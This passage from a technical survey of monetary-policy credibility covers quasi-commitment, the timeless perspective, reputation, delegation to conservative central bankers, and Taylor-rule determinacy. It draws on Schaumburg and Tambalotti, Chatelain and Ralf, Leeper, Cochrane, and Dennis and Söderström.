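$$V(z_0)=\min\,E_0\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(\beta q)^t\Big[\tfrac12\Big(\pi_t^2+\frac{\kappa}{\varepsilon}u_t^2\Big)+\beta(1-q)\,V(z_{t+1})\Big].$$

The discount factor becomes $\beta q$ because the plan reaches quarter $t$ only with probability $q^t$. The last term, the loss under a successor, depends only on the shock because a successor ignores old promises and resets the multiplier on inflation to zero.

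Firms do not know whether the current plan will still apply next quarter, so they average over both possibilities:

$$\pi_t=\kappa u_t+z_t+\beta\big[\,q\,E_t\pi_{t+1}+(1-q)\,E_t\pi^{\text{new}}_{t+1}\big].$$

Here $\pi_{t+1}$ is inflation if the plan survives and $\pi^{\text{new}}_{t+1}$ is inflation in the first quarter of a new plan. Firms are partly surprised in either case, but their forecasts are right on average.

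Within a plan, the central banker still follows $u_t=u_{t-1}-6\pi_t$. A lower $q$ makes her care less about a recession she has promised for a distant quarter, but it also makes firms respond less to the promise, and by the same factor. Solving the model for a shock of 1 gives these results:

| $q$ | Average life of a plan (quarters) | Inflation in quarter 0 | Quarter 1, plan survives | Quarter 1, new plan | Expected loss |
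|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 0.650 | 0.149 | – | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.680 | 0.165 | 0.544 | 1.43 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.712 | 0.182 | 0.570 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.818 | 0.243 | 0.655 | 1.84 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.983 | 0.347 | 0.786 | 2.39 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.023 | 0.374 | 0.819 | 2.53 |
| 0 (discretion) | 1 | 1.028 | – | 0.822 | 2.54 |

A plan that lasts five quarters on average achieves about 85% of the gain from full commitment. With other parameter values, Schaumburg and Tambalotti find that a plan achieves 75% of the gain if it lasts six quarters on average, and 90% if it lasts fourteen. If output matters as much as inflation in the loss function, achieving 75% takes an average of nineteen quarters.

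Doubt also makes a promise harder to keep. With full commitment, the output gap in quarter 1 is −4.79. With $q=0.5$, a central banker whose plan survives must accept a gap of −6.36, because firms had half expected a softer successor. Schaumburg and Tambalotti compare this to the position of Paul Volcker, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979, when few people believed it would bring inflation down. Their model cannot explain why he persisted, because $q$ is fixed and a central banker therefore gains no credibility by refusing to start again.

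Because $q$ is fixed, the model also makes replacement no more likely when the promised recession is deepest, even though the temptation to abandon a plan is strongest then. Schaumburg and Tambalotti accept that they assume credibility instead of explaining it.

### Does a little credibility differ from none?

Chatelain and Ralf argue that discretion differs in kind from quasi-commitment with any positive $q$. They calculate that inflation in quarter 0 is 0.57 when $q$ is one in ten million and 1.03 when $q$ is zero. They conclude that most of the gains from commitment come at extremely low credibility, and that Schaumburg and Tambalotti were wrong to treat discretion as the limit of quasi-commitment.

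The table above shows no such break. If $\rho=0.8$ is the share of the shock that remains after a quarter, inflation in quarter 0 is

$$\frac{\pi_0}{z_0}=\frac{\lambda}{1-\beta\rho\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the smaller root of $\beta q\lambda^2-(1+\beta q+\kappa\varepsilon)\lambda+1=0$. As $q$ approaches zero, $\lambda$ approaches $1/(1+\kappa\varepsilon)$ and the ratio approaches $1/(1+\kappa\varepsilon-\beta\rho)$. This is exactly the value under discretion.

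Chatelain and Ralf get a lower number because their formulas for the solution omit the inflation that firms expect under a successor, although this term is in their Phillips curve and still appears in their appendix. Omitting it amounts to assuming that firms expect any successor to deliver zero inflation. When $q$ is close to zero, firms are then almost certain of stable prices next quarter, although the successor will choose inflation of about 0.8.

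Their loss figures also leave out the successors. They report losses 7.4% above full commitment at $q=0.5$ and 10.9% above it at $q=0.1$. One can reproduce both figures by assuming that firms expect zero inflation from a successor and that no successor ever arrives. (The same calculation gives 11.4% at one in ten million, where they report 0.03%, so that entry looks like a numerical error.)

They also correctly point out that the central bank's response to inflation changes sign. Under discretion, the output gap is −6 times inflation. For any positive $q$, the rule that gives the output gap in terms of current inflation and the shock has a positive coefficient on inflation. But in the first quarter of every plan, the output gap is also −6 times inflation, whatever the value of $q$, and as $q$ falls, almost every quarter becomes a first quarter. If a plan with a tiny $q$ survived, it would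 look different from discretion, with inflation of 0.38 instead of 0.82 in quarter 1, but such a plan would almost never survive.

The method of solution does change at $q=0$, because the central banker no longer has a future of her own to plan for. *Ramsey Optimal Policy versus Multiple Equilibria with Fiscal and Monetary Interactions* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) excludes that case for this reason. But the outcome can still be continuous at a point where the method stops working. *Optimal Monetary Policy, Commitment, and Imperfect Credibility*, which also models plans that end at random, describes a continuum from pure discretion to full commitment.

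### Acting as if the plan were old

Woodford's timeless perspective asks the policy maker to behave as if the plan had begun long ago. In the cost-shock example, the central bank then applies $u_t=u_{t-1}-6\pi_t$ in quarter 0 as well, using the output gap of the quarter before. The multiplier on inflation starts at $u_{-1}/6$ instead of zero. If the plan really had been running for a long time, this would equal

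$$-0.650\,(z_{-1}+0.429\,z_{-2}+0.184\,z_{-3}+\dots).$$

If there were no earlier shocks, the multiplier is zero and the policy is the ordinary Ramsey plan. Otherwise, the central bank has to honour the promises it would have made in response to them.

A central bank that keeps to its plan gives up the gain from starting a new one. One quarter after a shock of 1, for example, its loss is 0.98 if it keeps to the plan and 0.86 if it starts a new one. When new shocks arrive every quarter, the forgone gain averages only about 0.6% of the total expected loss, because the bank gives it up once while the shocks never stop.

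It is less clear what to do if the central bank was following another policy before date 0. Suppose it had used discretion when the shock arrived, so that the output gap was −6.17 instead of the −3.90 it would have been under an old plan. Starting from the actual −6.17 gives a loss of 1.16, and starting from the hypothetical −3.90 gives a loss of 0.98.

Schaumburg and Tambalotti point out that if every new central banker took the timeless perspective, each would continue her predecessor's plan, whatever the value of $q$. Replacement would then not matter. But nothing in the game makes her take this perspective. It is a standard of conduct that works only if policy makers accept it.

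*Optimal Monetary Policy with Heterogeneous Agents* (Dávila and Schaab, 2022) extends the approach to households that differ in wealth. A central bank that chooses afresh then has an added temptation to lower the real interest rate, because doing so helps indebted households, who value extra income more than savers do. This leads to more inflation under discretion.

Dávila and Schaab find that the central bank's objective needs two penalties to make policy consistent, one on inflation and one concerning distribution. These penalties have the same purpose as the weight on savers' returns that kept the later government to its predecessor's plan in the two-period tax example. The best long-run inflation rate under commitment is still zero.

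### The threat of lost trust

Chari and Kehoe in 1990 and Nancy Stokey in 1991 asked what a government might do if it could not commit. Such a government no longer leads, but it may keep to a good policy because people remember what it did and it fears losing their trust.

QuantEcon applies this theory to Calvo's money model. At each date, people's expectations determine current inflation, and the government then chooses money growth. If it does what they expected, they continue to expect the same plan. If it does anything else, they expect a worse plan from the next date. Since current inflation can no longer change, the best deviation is to withdraw no money and avoid the cost of the taxes. With the earlier numbers, this saves $u_t^2$, so the government keeps to its plan if

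$$u_t^2\le\beta\,(v_{t+1}-v^{\text{bad}}),$$

where $v_{t+1}$ is welfare from the next date under the plan and $v^{\text{bad}}$ is welfare under the worse one.

In the simplest worse plan, people never again expect the government to withdraw money. The government then has no reason to withdraw any, so the expectation is correct, and welfare is 6.6667. The government is most tempted to abandon the Ramsey plan in the long run, when money growth is −10.76%. Deviating then gains 0.0116 but loses $0.85\times(6.8324-6.6667)=0.141$. The loss is about twelve times the gain, so the Ramsey plan can last even though nobody has committed to it.

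The same threat can sustain many other policies. The government would keep withdrawing money at any constant rate from zero to 18.7% per period if people expected it to, although at 18.7% the policy is worth little more than doing nothing. Harsher punishments sustain even more policies, if people can believe them. A credible plan therefore needs a second credible plan to follow a deviation, the second plan needs a third, and so on.

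Dilip Abreu got around this by making a plan its own punishment. In QuantEcon's example, the money supply grows by 10% for ten periods, and the Ramsey plan then starts from its beginning. A government that deviates during the ten bad periods has to start them again. With $\beta=0.85$, this plan is worth 6.33, and the government would rather finish it than restart it. (QuantEcon's code for this step mistakenly doubles the cost of changing the money supply, but correcting this does not change the conclusion.) This punishment can sustain any constant rate of money growth from −26% to +7%.

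The theory therefore shows how a good policy could survive, but not why people would expect that policy instead of a bad one. QuantEcon asks whether the government in such a plan chooses its policy or only confirms what people forecast. Unlike a Ramsey leader, this government may be stuck with a bad policy because people expect it.

The punishment also has to be believable. After a lapse, everyone would be better off if people forgave the government and returned to the good plan. If the government expects forgiveness, the threat won't deter it. The threat also fails if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last period the government would withdraw no money, whatever it had done before. It would therefore have nothing to lose by breaking the plan in the period before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

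In *Credible Forward Guidance*, Nakata and Sunakawa (2018) study a central bank that cannot cut interest rates any further in a recession. The bank can still help by promising to keep rates low after the recession, but once the recession ends, it will be tempted to raise them early. They argue that the bank may keep its word if breaking it would make such promises useless in future recessions.

With reputation, the government never breaks a plan that satisfies the incentive condition, whereas under quasi-commitment it breaks plans regularly. Fujiwara, Kam and Sunakawa (2019), in *On two notions of imperfect credibility in optimal monetary policies*, still find that if $q$ is high enough, inflation and output respond to a cost shock under quasi-commitment in much the same way as in a model where people punish a deviation for a certain number of periods.

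### Making policy hard to change

In 1977, Kydland and Prescott suggested that new policy rules passed by Congress take effect only after two years. In their 1980 article, they considered institutions that would restrict later governments, such as a constitutional amendment requiring a balanced budget, or procedures that make policy slow to change.

A delay works well in the two-period tax example. If a new tax on savings could apply only to savings that people had not yet made, the government could not surprise anyone, and welfare would be 0.810, as under full commitment. But a delay also slows the response to emergencies, so Kydland and Prescott allowed for exceptions, which require someone to decide what counts as an emergency.

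A balanced-budget rule prevents a government from leaving debts that its successors might want to repudiate or inflate away, but it also prevents useful borrowing. Suppose a government needs 0.21 per household in a year of war and 0.09 in the following year, and can tax only work. With a balanced budget, the tax rates are 30% and 10%, and the distortion costs 0.050 in total. If it can borrow without interest, it can set a rate of 18.4% in both years, which lowers the cost to 0.034.

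Changing a plan may also be costly even without a special law. Chatelain and Ralf point out that if making a new plan had a fixed cost, policy makers would start again mainly after large shocks. In the cost-shock example, the gain from starting again grows with the square of the shock, so it is at most 0.18 after a shock of 1 but at most 0.73 after a shock of 2. A fixed cost of 0.25 would protect the plan in the first case but not in the second. Firms would expect this, so promises would be weakest after the largest shocks, which matter most.

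### Choosing who decides

Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that society appoint a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than society does. The Barro–Gordon model shows why this might help. In the earlier example, the policy maker wanted output 2% above its natural level. Suppose a random shock with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points also hits output, after people have formed their expectations but before the central banker acts.

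| Central banker | Average inflation | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shares society's aims | 2% | 5.00 |
| Gives inflation three times the weight | 0.67% | 3.47 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 4.00 |
| Aims for natural output | 0 | 3.00 |

A moderately conservative central banker is better than one who cares only about inflation and so does nothing to offset shocks to output. The arrangement in the last row is as good as full commitment. Chatelain and Ralf remark, rather sarcastically, that Rogoff could simply have assumed a central banker with a smaller inflation bias.

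In the cost-shock model, the central bank already aims for the efficient level of output, but it still helps to appoint a conservative central banker, who puts more weight on inflation than society does. The best one gives it 4.8 times society's weight. She sets the output gap at −29 times inflation, so firms expect less inflation and raise their prices less. Society's loss falls from 2.54 to 1.69, which is about 70% of the gain from full commitment. The loss stays above the 1.34 reached under full commitment because she chooses policy afresh each quarter and so cannot promise a recession that outlasts the shock.

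Governments can also give the central bank a target. In Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues' *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, a central bank that cannot commit does much worse than one that follows an inflation target.

Delegation depends on the government leaving the central bank alone. A government that could dismiss the central banker whenever her policy became unpopular would be as tempted to depart from the plan as before. The commitment therefore depends on the law that protects her, which a later parliament could repeal. Delegation may still be an improvement, since repealing a law takes longer and attracts more attention than changing an interest rate.

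### Promises that societies already keep

Some economists think the theory exaggerates the danger. Chatelain and Ralf quote John Taylor, who wrote in 1983 that in other cases of time inconsistency "society seems to have found ways" to bring about the better policy. Kydland and Prescott themselves used the example of patents. Once an invention exists, cancelling its patent would lower the price, but governments rarely do so. Taylor could not see why governments would fail to adopt zero inflation if it was so obviously superior.

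Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, objected to using the theory to explain the high inflation of the 1970s. He pointed instead to the Vietnam War, the end of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates and two rises in the price of oil. He also noted that Volcker and Margaret Thatcher accepted great economic losses to bring inflation down soon after economists had explained why policy makers would not do this. He thought they had "probably never even heard of" the problem.

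These replies are persuasive against the claim that central banks inevitably produce too much inflation. They do not show that the temptation is imaginary, because patent law and independent central banks are ways of resisting it. They also concern promises that are easy to check, since anyone can see whether a patent is still valid or whether inflation is near zero. But the best plan after a cost shock requires the central bank to keep output low even after inflation has fallen below target, and the public would find that promise much harder to check.

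## Simple policy rules and the starting value of the instrument

Many models of monetary policy use a fixed rule in place of a policy maker with aims and a plan. For example, the rule might raise the interest rate by 1.5 points whenever inflation rises by one point. Households and firms still look ahead, so inflation remains a jump variable.

The rule does not specify whether the interest rate is predetermined or free to jump. Blanchard and Kahn's condition for a unique outcome requires as many stable roots as predetermined variables, so this assumption determines which rules satisfy it. Economists usually let the interest rate jump. Chatelain and Ralf argue that the Stackelberg game implies that the interest rate is predetermined, and that letting it jump has led economists to recommend the wrong rules.

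### Leeper's two rules

Leeper (1991), in *Equilibria under ‘active’ and ‘passive’ monetary and fiscal policies*, studied an economy in which households receive a fixed amount of goods each period, hold money and government bonds, and pay a lump-sum tax. The central bank adjusts the interest rate $R_t$ to current inflation, and the government adjusts the tax $\tau_t$ to the debt $b_{t-1}$ left from the previous period. Measured as deviations from normal values, the rules are

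$$R_t=\alpha\pi_t+\theta_t,\qquad \tau_t=\gamma b_{t-1}+\psi_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ and $\psi_t$ are random shocks. Leeper called the rules ad hoc because he did not derive them from anyone's objectives.

With a fixed supply of goods, the real interest rate is constant, so the nominal rate moves only with expected inflation. Combining this with the central bank's rule gives

$$E_t\pi_{t+1}=\alpha\beta\,\pi_t+\beta\theta_t.$$

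Interest makes the debt grow and taxes reduce it. Leaving out money, as later versions of the model do, the debt equation is

$$b_t=\Big(\frac1\beta-\gamma\Big)b_{t-1}-\frac{\bar b}{\beta}\,(\pi_t-E_{t-1}\pi_t)-\psi_t,$$

where $\bar b$ is the normal level of debt. The middle term is there because bonds promise a fixed sum of money, so unexpected inflation reduces what the government owes in real terms.

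The inflation root is $\alpha\beta$ and the debt root is $1/\beta-\gamma$. Leeper counts one predetermined variable, the debt, so a unique bounded solution needs one stable root and one unstable root. With $\beta=0.99$, the inflation root is unstable if $\alpha$ exceeds 1.01, and the debt root is stable if $\gamma$ lies between 0.01 and 2.01.

| $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | Inflation root | Debt root | Monetary policy | Fiscal policy | Bounded solutions |
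|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.485 | 0.910 | active | passive | one |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.495 | 1.010 | passive | active | one |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.910 | passive | passive | infinitely many |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.485 | 1.010 | active | active | none |

As Bai and Leeper (2017) put it, an active authority is free to pursue its own objective, while a passive one has to support it.

When monetary policy is active and fiscal policy passive, only monetary shocks affect inflation. A shock that adds one point to the interest rate rule for a single period lowers inflation by 0.67 points, and taxes then adjust to keep the debt from exploding. Most models used by central banks assume this combination of policies. Leeper (2023), in *Monetary-Fiscal Policy Interactions for Central Bankers*, uses the term "money-only perspective" for the belief that monetary policy can in principle always control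 inflation. In the 1991 model, monetary policy can do so only if the government raises taxes when its debt rises.

With the roles reversed, the debt determines inflation. Suppose the government unexpectedly cuts taxes by 1% of its debt and nobody expects higher taxes later. Prices then jump by about 1%, which reduces the real debt to what the remaining taxes can pay for. Economists call this the fiscal theory of the price level.

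If both authorities are passive, inflation could start at 2% and fall to 0.99% and then 0.49%, but it could also start at any other value. This is one reason for the Taylor principle, which requires the interest rate to rise by more than inflation. Davig and Leeper report a common claim that inflation may become high and variable when central banks violate the principle.

### The argument by analogy

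*Policy Maker's Credibility with Predetermined Instruments for Forward-Looking Targets* points out that Leeper never says that the interest rate can jump. Readers can infer this only from the number of stable roots he requires. His rule contains neither the past interest rate nor the expected future one, and Chatelain and Ralf argue that such a rule does not determine whether the interest rate can jump.

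How the instrument's starting value is determined depends on which game the model resembles. In a game against nature, which Blanchard and Kahn's count follows, the instrument jumps. In a Stackelberg game, the leader's multiplier on inflation is zero at the start. This determines the starting value of the instrument, and the policy rule then links starting inflation to that value.

Applied to Leeper's economy, this reasoning makes the interest rate predetermined alongside the debt. Taxes can still jump, because they respond to a variable that the government inherits. With two predetermined variables, both roots have to be stable, so the unique solution now belongs to the passive–passive case. Starting inflation is

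$$\pi_0=\frac{R_0-\theta_0}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and no shock, a starting interest rate half a point above normal would mean inflation one point above target, and this gap would then roughly halve each period.

### What changes in the Phillips-curve example

The cost-shock example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose the central bank follows the rule $u_t=F\pi_t+F_zz_t$, where $u_t$ is the output gap and $z_t$ the cost shock. Substituting the rule into the Phillips curve gives inflation a root of

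$$\frac{1-\kappa F}{\beta}.$$

With $\kappa=0.1275$ and $\beta=0.99$, this root is stable if $F$ lies between 0.08 and 15.6. If the output gap is predetermined, $F$ must therefore lie inside this range, as the Ramsey value of 4.51 does, giving a root of 0.43. If the output gap can jump, $F$ must lie outside the range, as the value of −6 under discretion does, giving a root of 1.78.

The range for a jumping instrument has no outer limits, so it includes some very odd policies. With $F=20$ and no separate response to the shock, the central bank would commit to raising output by 20% for every point of inflation. In the only bounded solution, a cost shock of 1 would then lower inflation to −0.43 and reduce output by 8.5%.

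A small mistake also has different effects under the two kinds of rule. Suppose inflation starts 0.1 points above the solution. With a root of 0.43, the difference shrinks to 0.04 points in the next quarter. With a root of 1.78, it grows to one point after a year and 10 points after two years, when output would be 61% lower than in the solution.

Chatelain and Ralf conclude that a rule with an unstable root works only if the policy maker knows the economy's parameters with infinite precision. However, if $\kappa$ were really 0.15, a bank that kept to $F=-6$ would still have a bounded solution, with inflation starting at 0.90 instead of 1.03. The bank would not need to know $\kappa$, but firms would have to know enough about the economy to start at 0.90.

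### Who believes in the explosion?

Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, criticizes the usual approach in its simplest form. If the interest rate responds to inflation with a coefficient of 1.5 and the real rate is constant, inflation that starts one percentage point above the bounded solution is 1.5 points above it in the next period and 58 points above it after ten periods. Instead of bringing high inflation back down, the policy makes inflation explode from every starting value except one, and economists assume that the economy starts at that value.

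Cochrane finds nothing in the model to justify this assumption. Households that optimise will not hold ever-growing real wealth without spending it, which rules out some explosions in real quantities. But prices can rise without limit while real quantities stay the same. Many economists have proposed extra policies to exclude these paths. Cochrane replies that a policy that only stops a high inflation does not rule out the path leading up to it. The path is excluded only if people believe that the government would choose to "blow up the economy" even though it had ordinary ways to end the inflation.

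A coefficient below −1 also produces a unique bounded solution, although inflation on any other path would swing between ever larger positive and negative values. This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that a central bank raises interest rates to cool the economy. In a 2019 passage that Chatelain and Ralf quote, Cochrane writes, "No central bank on this planet describes its inflation-control efforts this way."

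In *Inflation Determination with Taylor Rules*, McCallum (2008) answered an earlier draft of Cochrane's article. He accepted that the usual argument does not exclude explosive inflation, but defended the bounded solution on the grounds that people have to learn how the economy behaves from data. If they keep collecting data and estimate a correctly specified model by least squares, their estimates can converge to the bounded solution, but the probability that they converge to an explosive one is zero.

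The Taylor principle has a more natural role in this account. In the simple model, current inflation equals expected inflation divided by the coefficient in the rule. If people expect inflation to be one percentage point too high and the coefficient is 1.5, actual inflation is only 0.67 points too high, so they revise their forecast down. If the coefficient is 0.5, actual inflation is two points too high, so they revise their forecast up.

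Cochrane had dismissed learnability as one of several "almost philosophical principles" that go beyond the standard definition of an equilibrium. McCallum's reply seems reasonable, since rational expectations assume that people know how the economy works, and it is fair to ask how they found out. But his defence depends on people learning in roughly this way.

It also creates a problem for Chatelain and Ralf's ranges. If the output gap responds to inflation immediately, a forecast one point too high raises current inflation by 0.56 points when $F=-6$, but by 2.33 points when $F=4.51$. People who learn from data would therefore move towards the solution under the first rule and away from it under the second.

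We cannot tell from data on interest rates and inflation which view is right. In Leeper's model with active monetary policy, a regression of the interest rate on inflation estimates the persistence of the monetary shock divided by $\beta$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1.5$ and a shock that shrinks by 20% each period, the estimate would be 0.81, so the policy would look passive. The regression fails because the data never include the bank's response to inflation that departs from the solution, as both Leeper and Cochrane explain.

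Chatelain and Ralf cite Cochrane in support, but he does not favour their remedy. He prefers the fiscal theory, which also has an unstable root. That root belongs to real debt, and household optimisation does rule out explosive debt.

### Where the analogy is weak

Under a fixed rule, the policy maker does not minimise a loss or set a multiplier to zero, so nothing in the model determines the starting value of the instrument. In the Phillips-curve example with the Ramsey coefficients, inflation is 0.65 if the output gap starts at −3.90 and 0.85 if it starts at −3. Both paths are stable and follow the same rule. Only the optimisation problem, which the fixed rule leaves out, would explain why the economy should start on the first path.

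Blanchard and Kahn call a variable predetermined if people know its value one period earlier. If inflation can respond to today's news and the interest rate responds to today's inflation, the interest rate also responds to today's news, so it is not predetermined. A central bank could fix its rate in advance, but if firms then set prices that did not match that rate, the bank would have to change the rate or break its rule.

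A rule with a lag avoids this difficulty. The Ramsey plan for the cost shock can take the form $u_t=u_{t-1}-6\pi_t$, where last quarter's output gap, $u_{t-1}$, is predetermined under any definition. The usual count then implies that the plan is the only solution, as it did with the lagged tax in the small-firm example.

But the count also requires one unstable root, here 2.35. If inflation started slightly too high under this rule, the error would eventually grow by that factor each quarter. The leader rules out such a path because it would be a terrible plan, but the leader does not set firms' expectations directly. So a central bank that announces the best plan in this form still depends, like a bank with a simple rule, on firms not expecting an explosive path.

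*Policy Maker's Credibility with Predetermined Instruments for Forward-Looking Targets* ends by recommending that economists stop using simple rules and give the policy maker an objective, as they already do for households. This recommendation does not depend on the analogy. If economists keep using simple rules, Chatelain and Ralf want the rules' coefficients to match those of a Ramsey plan.

### The best policy in Leeper's economy

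Chatelain and Ralf applied their advice to Leeper's economy by solving it as a Stackelberg game. The policy maker's loss increases when inflation, debt, the interest rate or the budget surplus deviates from its normal value. There is a unique best plan as long as both instruments have some weight in the loss and the plan has some chance of surviving each period. Under this plan, the interest rate never changes, inflation is at its target from date 0, and taxes respond to debt strongly enough to stabilise it.

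The interest rate stays fixed because it affects only the inflation that people expect next period, and inflation in this economy has no persistence to counteract. Moving the rate would only add to the loss. If a deviation of the surplus adds 100 times as much to the loss as an equal deviation of the debt, the best plan raises taxes by 0.10 for each unit of excess debt, which gives the debt a root of 0.91.

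In Leeper's terms, both policies are passive, the combination for which he found infinitely many solutions. This is consistent with there being one best path, because announcing the interest rate and tax rule that go with that path does not ensure that the economy follows it. For example, inflation could be 5% at date 0 and on target afterwards, and all the private sector's conditions would still hold. The formula $\pi_0=(R_0-\theta_0)/\alpha$ cannot exclude this outcome, because $\alpha$ is now zero and current inflation cannot be inferred from the interest rate.

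The solution also depends on a simplification by Chatelain and Ralf, who replace the actual real return on government bonds with its expected value and so remove the effect of surprise inflation on debt. With that effect restored, a leader that inherited too much debt would want some inflation at date 0 to reduce it. If one per cent of excess debt did as much harm as one per cent of inflation, the leader would remove about half the excess this way. It would still fix the interest rate afterwards, but every later government with excess debt would be tempted to do the same.

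### From one rule to the other

Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *Hopf Bifurcation from new-Keynesian Taylor rule to Ramsey Optimal Policy*, make the comparison in a model where the central bank sets an interest rate $i_t$ and households decide how much to spend:

$$u_t=E_tu_{t+1}-0.5\,(i_t-E_t\pi_{t+1}).$$

The Phillips curve is as before, with $\kappa=0.1$. Inflation and the output gap can both jump. A unique solution requires two unstable roots if the interest rate can also jump, and two stable roots if the interest rate and its previous value are both predetermined.

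| Rule | Coefficient on inflation | Coefficient on output gap | Size of both roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common Taylor rule | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.16 |
| Ramsey, with equal weights on inflation and the interest rate | 2.16 | −0.99 | 0.79 |

(The article gives 2.22 and −0.83 for the Ramsey rule because its computer program has the wrong sign in one entry of a matrix. The full Ramsey rule also responds directly to shocks.)

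In both rows the roots are a pair of complex numbers, so inflation and output oscillate. The oscillations die out under the Ramsey rule and would grow under the Taylor rule. As the coefficients move from one rule to the other, the size of the roots passes through 1. This change in the system's behaviour is a bifurcation, called a Hopf bifurcation because a complex pair of roots causes it. Chatelain and Ralf attribute it to the economist's decision about whether the interest rate can jump, not to any event in the economy.

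Both rules have a coefficient on inflation above one, so the Taylor principle does not distinguish between them. Chatelain and Ralf prove that two stable roots also require a negative coefficient on the output gap, so the central bank would have to cut interest rates when output is high. This follows from the demand equation, in which a higher real interest rate leads households to postpone spending, so that output tomorrow is higher for a given level of output today.

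No central bank describes its policy that way either, so Cochrane's complaint about realism applies to both rules. Chatelain and Ralf recognise the difficulty and suggest a different model of demand, in which higher interest rates reduce future output by making capital more expensive. If the effect of output on future inflation also changes sign, stability requires positive coefficients on both inflation and output. The disagreement is then partly about how interest rates affect the economy, which classifying the instrument cannot resolve.

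By September 2024, the citation database Crossref listed three works that cite Chatelain and Ralf's bifurcation article, all by Chatelain and Ralf themselves. Crossref misses many working papers and books, so this count is only a rough measure of the response to the argument. The wider debate about selecting solutions continues, for example in *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods* (2026).

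## Evidence on the value and the practice of commitment

Economists have measured how much a central bank would gain from following a leader's plan instead of choosing afresh each quarter, and have tested whether the Federal Reserve's past behaviour is consistent with such a plan. In most of this work the central bank does not aim for output above its natural level, so commitment helps only by improving the response to shocks.

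### Measuring the gain

One measure of the value of commitment is the percentage by which it lowers the loss. In the cost-shock example, the loss falls by 47%, from 2.54 under discretion to 1.34 under the plan. This percentage does not depend on the size of the shocks, so it cannot show whether the gain is large enough to matter.

The other measure is the inflation equivalent, the permanent deviation of inflation from target that would do as much harm as the lack of commitment. If $L$ is the average loss per period and squared inflation has a weight of 1, it is

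$$\hat\pi=\sqrt{L_{\text{discretion}}-L_{\text{commitment}}}.$$

If new cost shocks with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points arrive every quarter in the example, the inflation equivalent is 0.155 points a quarter, or about 0.6 points a year. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the inflation equivalent but leaves the percentage at 47%.

Dennis and Söderström (2006), in *How Important Is Precommitment for Monetary Policy?*, calculated the gain in three models that other economists had estimated on American data. Across a range of reasonable loss functions, the inflation equivalent runs from 0.05 to 3.6 percentage points. Their loss function adds $\lambda$ times the squared output gap and $\nu$ times the squared change in the interest rate to squared inflation. For $\lambda=0.5$ and $\nu=0.1$, their 2002 working paper gives these results:

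| Model | Equations | Loss under commitment | Loss under discretion | Reduction in loss | Inflation equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudebusch | 2 | 4.50 | 4.52 | 0.5% | 0.15 points |
| Fuhrer and Moore | 6 | 9.83 | 12.22 | 19.6% | 1.55 points |
| Orphanides and Wieland | 12 | 3.06 | 4.23 | 27.6% | 1.08 points |

The gain from commitment almost vanishes in the Rudebusch model because expected inflation has a weight of only 0.29 in its Phillips curve, people form their expectations from last quarter's information, and policy affects the economy with a lag. A central bank cannot influence expectations in the quarter of a shock if people formed them before the shock. When Dennis and Söderström changed the timing in a small model of their own, the inflation equivalent fell from 0.88 to 0.57 with expectations based on old information, and to 0.52 when policy also worked with a lag.

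In the same small model, the gain from commitment grows with the weight on expected inflation in the Phillips curve until that weight reaches about 0.6, and then shrinks. When price setters look mainly to the future, inflation has less momentum, so even a central bank without commitment can control it fairly well.

### Loss functions and shocks

The results depend heavily on the loss function. In the Fuhrer–Moore model, removing the penalty on interest-rate changes raises the inflation equivalent from 1.55 to 2.82 points. Also raising the weight on output from 0.5 to 2 brings the inflation equivalent to 3.60, the top of the range. In all three models, a higher weight on output makes commitment more valuable. A central bank that cares more about output is more tempted to abandon a promised recession.

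*Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Macroeconomic Models* (Debortoli, Maih and Nunes, 2014) studies a larger model, published by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters in 2007. In that model, prices and wages are sticky, consumers are slow to change their habits, and firms face costs when they adjust investment. Losing all commitment does as much harm as a permanent inflation deviation of about 0.47 percentage points, or a permanent output gap of 8.5%. The output gap figure is so large only because the loss function gives the squared output gap a weight of 0.003.

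The value of commitment also depends on the source of the shocks. In the Smets–Wouters model, a central bank can offset shifts in demand or productivity almost equally well with or without commitment. Commitment is most valuable after a wage-markup shock, when workers seek wage increases that productivity does not justify. Such a shock raises inflation and lowers the output the central bank can achieve without more inflation. An economist who attributes most fluctuations to demand will therefore find little value in commitment.

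Commitment is also worth more when shocks last longer, as in the cost-shock example. After a one-quarter shock, people expect inflation to return to target the next quarter even under discretion, so a leader has no high expectations to lower. Dennis and Söderström do not vary persistence, so their results show only the effects of model structure and preferences.

All of these models leave out the loss from excessive long-run inflation, which may be larger. Afrouzi and colleagues study an economy in which a central bank without commitment also chooses too much inflation in the long run. If the elasticity of substitution between goods falls permanently, firms gain more power over prices and long-run inflation rises. Inflation overshoots its new long-run level and then declines slowly. Models that assume an efficient long-run level of output exclude this loss.

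### How much credibility is enough

Under quasi-commitment, where a plan survives each quarter with probability $q$, economists can also ask how the gain grows as plans become more durable. Schaumburg and Tambalotti calculated this for a small model with shocks that last one quarter. Adding the value of $q$ to their figures gives:

| Average life of a plan | $q$ | Share of the gain from full commitment |
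|---|---|---|
| 2 quarters | 0.50 | 39% |
| 3 quarters | 0.67 | 57% |
| 6 quarters | 0.83 | 78% |
| 14 quarters | 0.93 | 90% |

They concluded that most of the gain comes at low levels of credibility. Using the Smets–Wouters model, Debortoli and colleagues found, by contrast, that a little credibility brings little benefit and that a central bank close to full commitment would lose a lot from a small lapse.

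Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of scale. Schaumburg and Tambalotti measure credibility by the average life of a plan, and an average of three quarters sounds short. Debortoli and colleagues measure it by $q$, and note that the shape of the curve depends on this choice. On their scale, going halfway to full commitment achieves only 39% of the gain, even in the table above.

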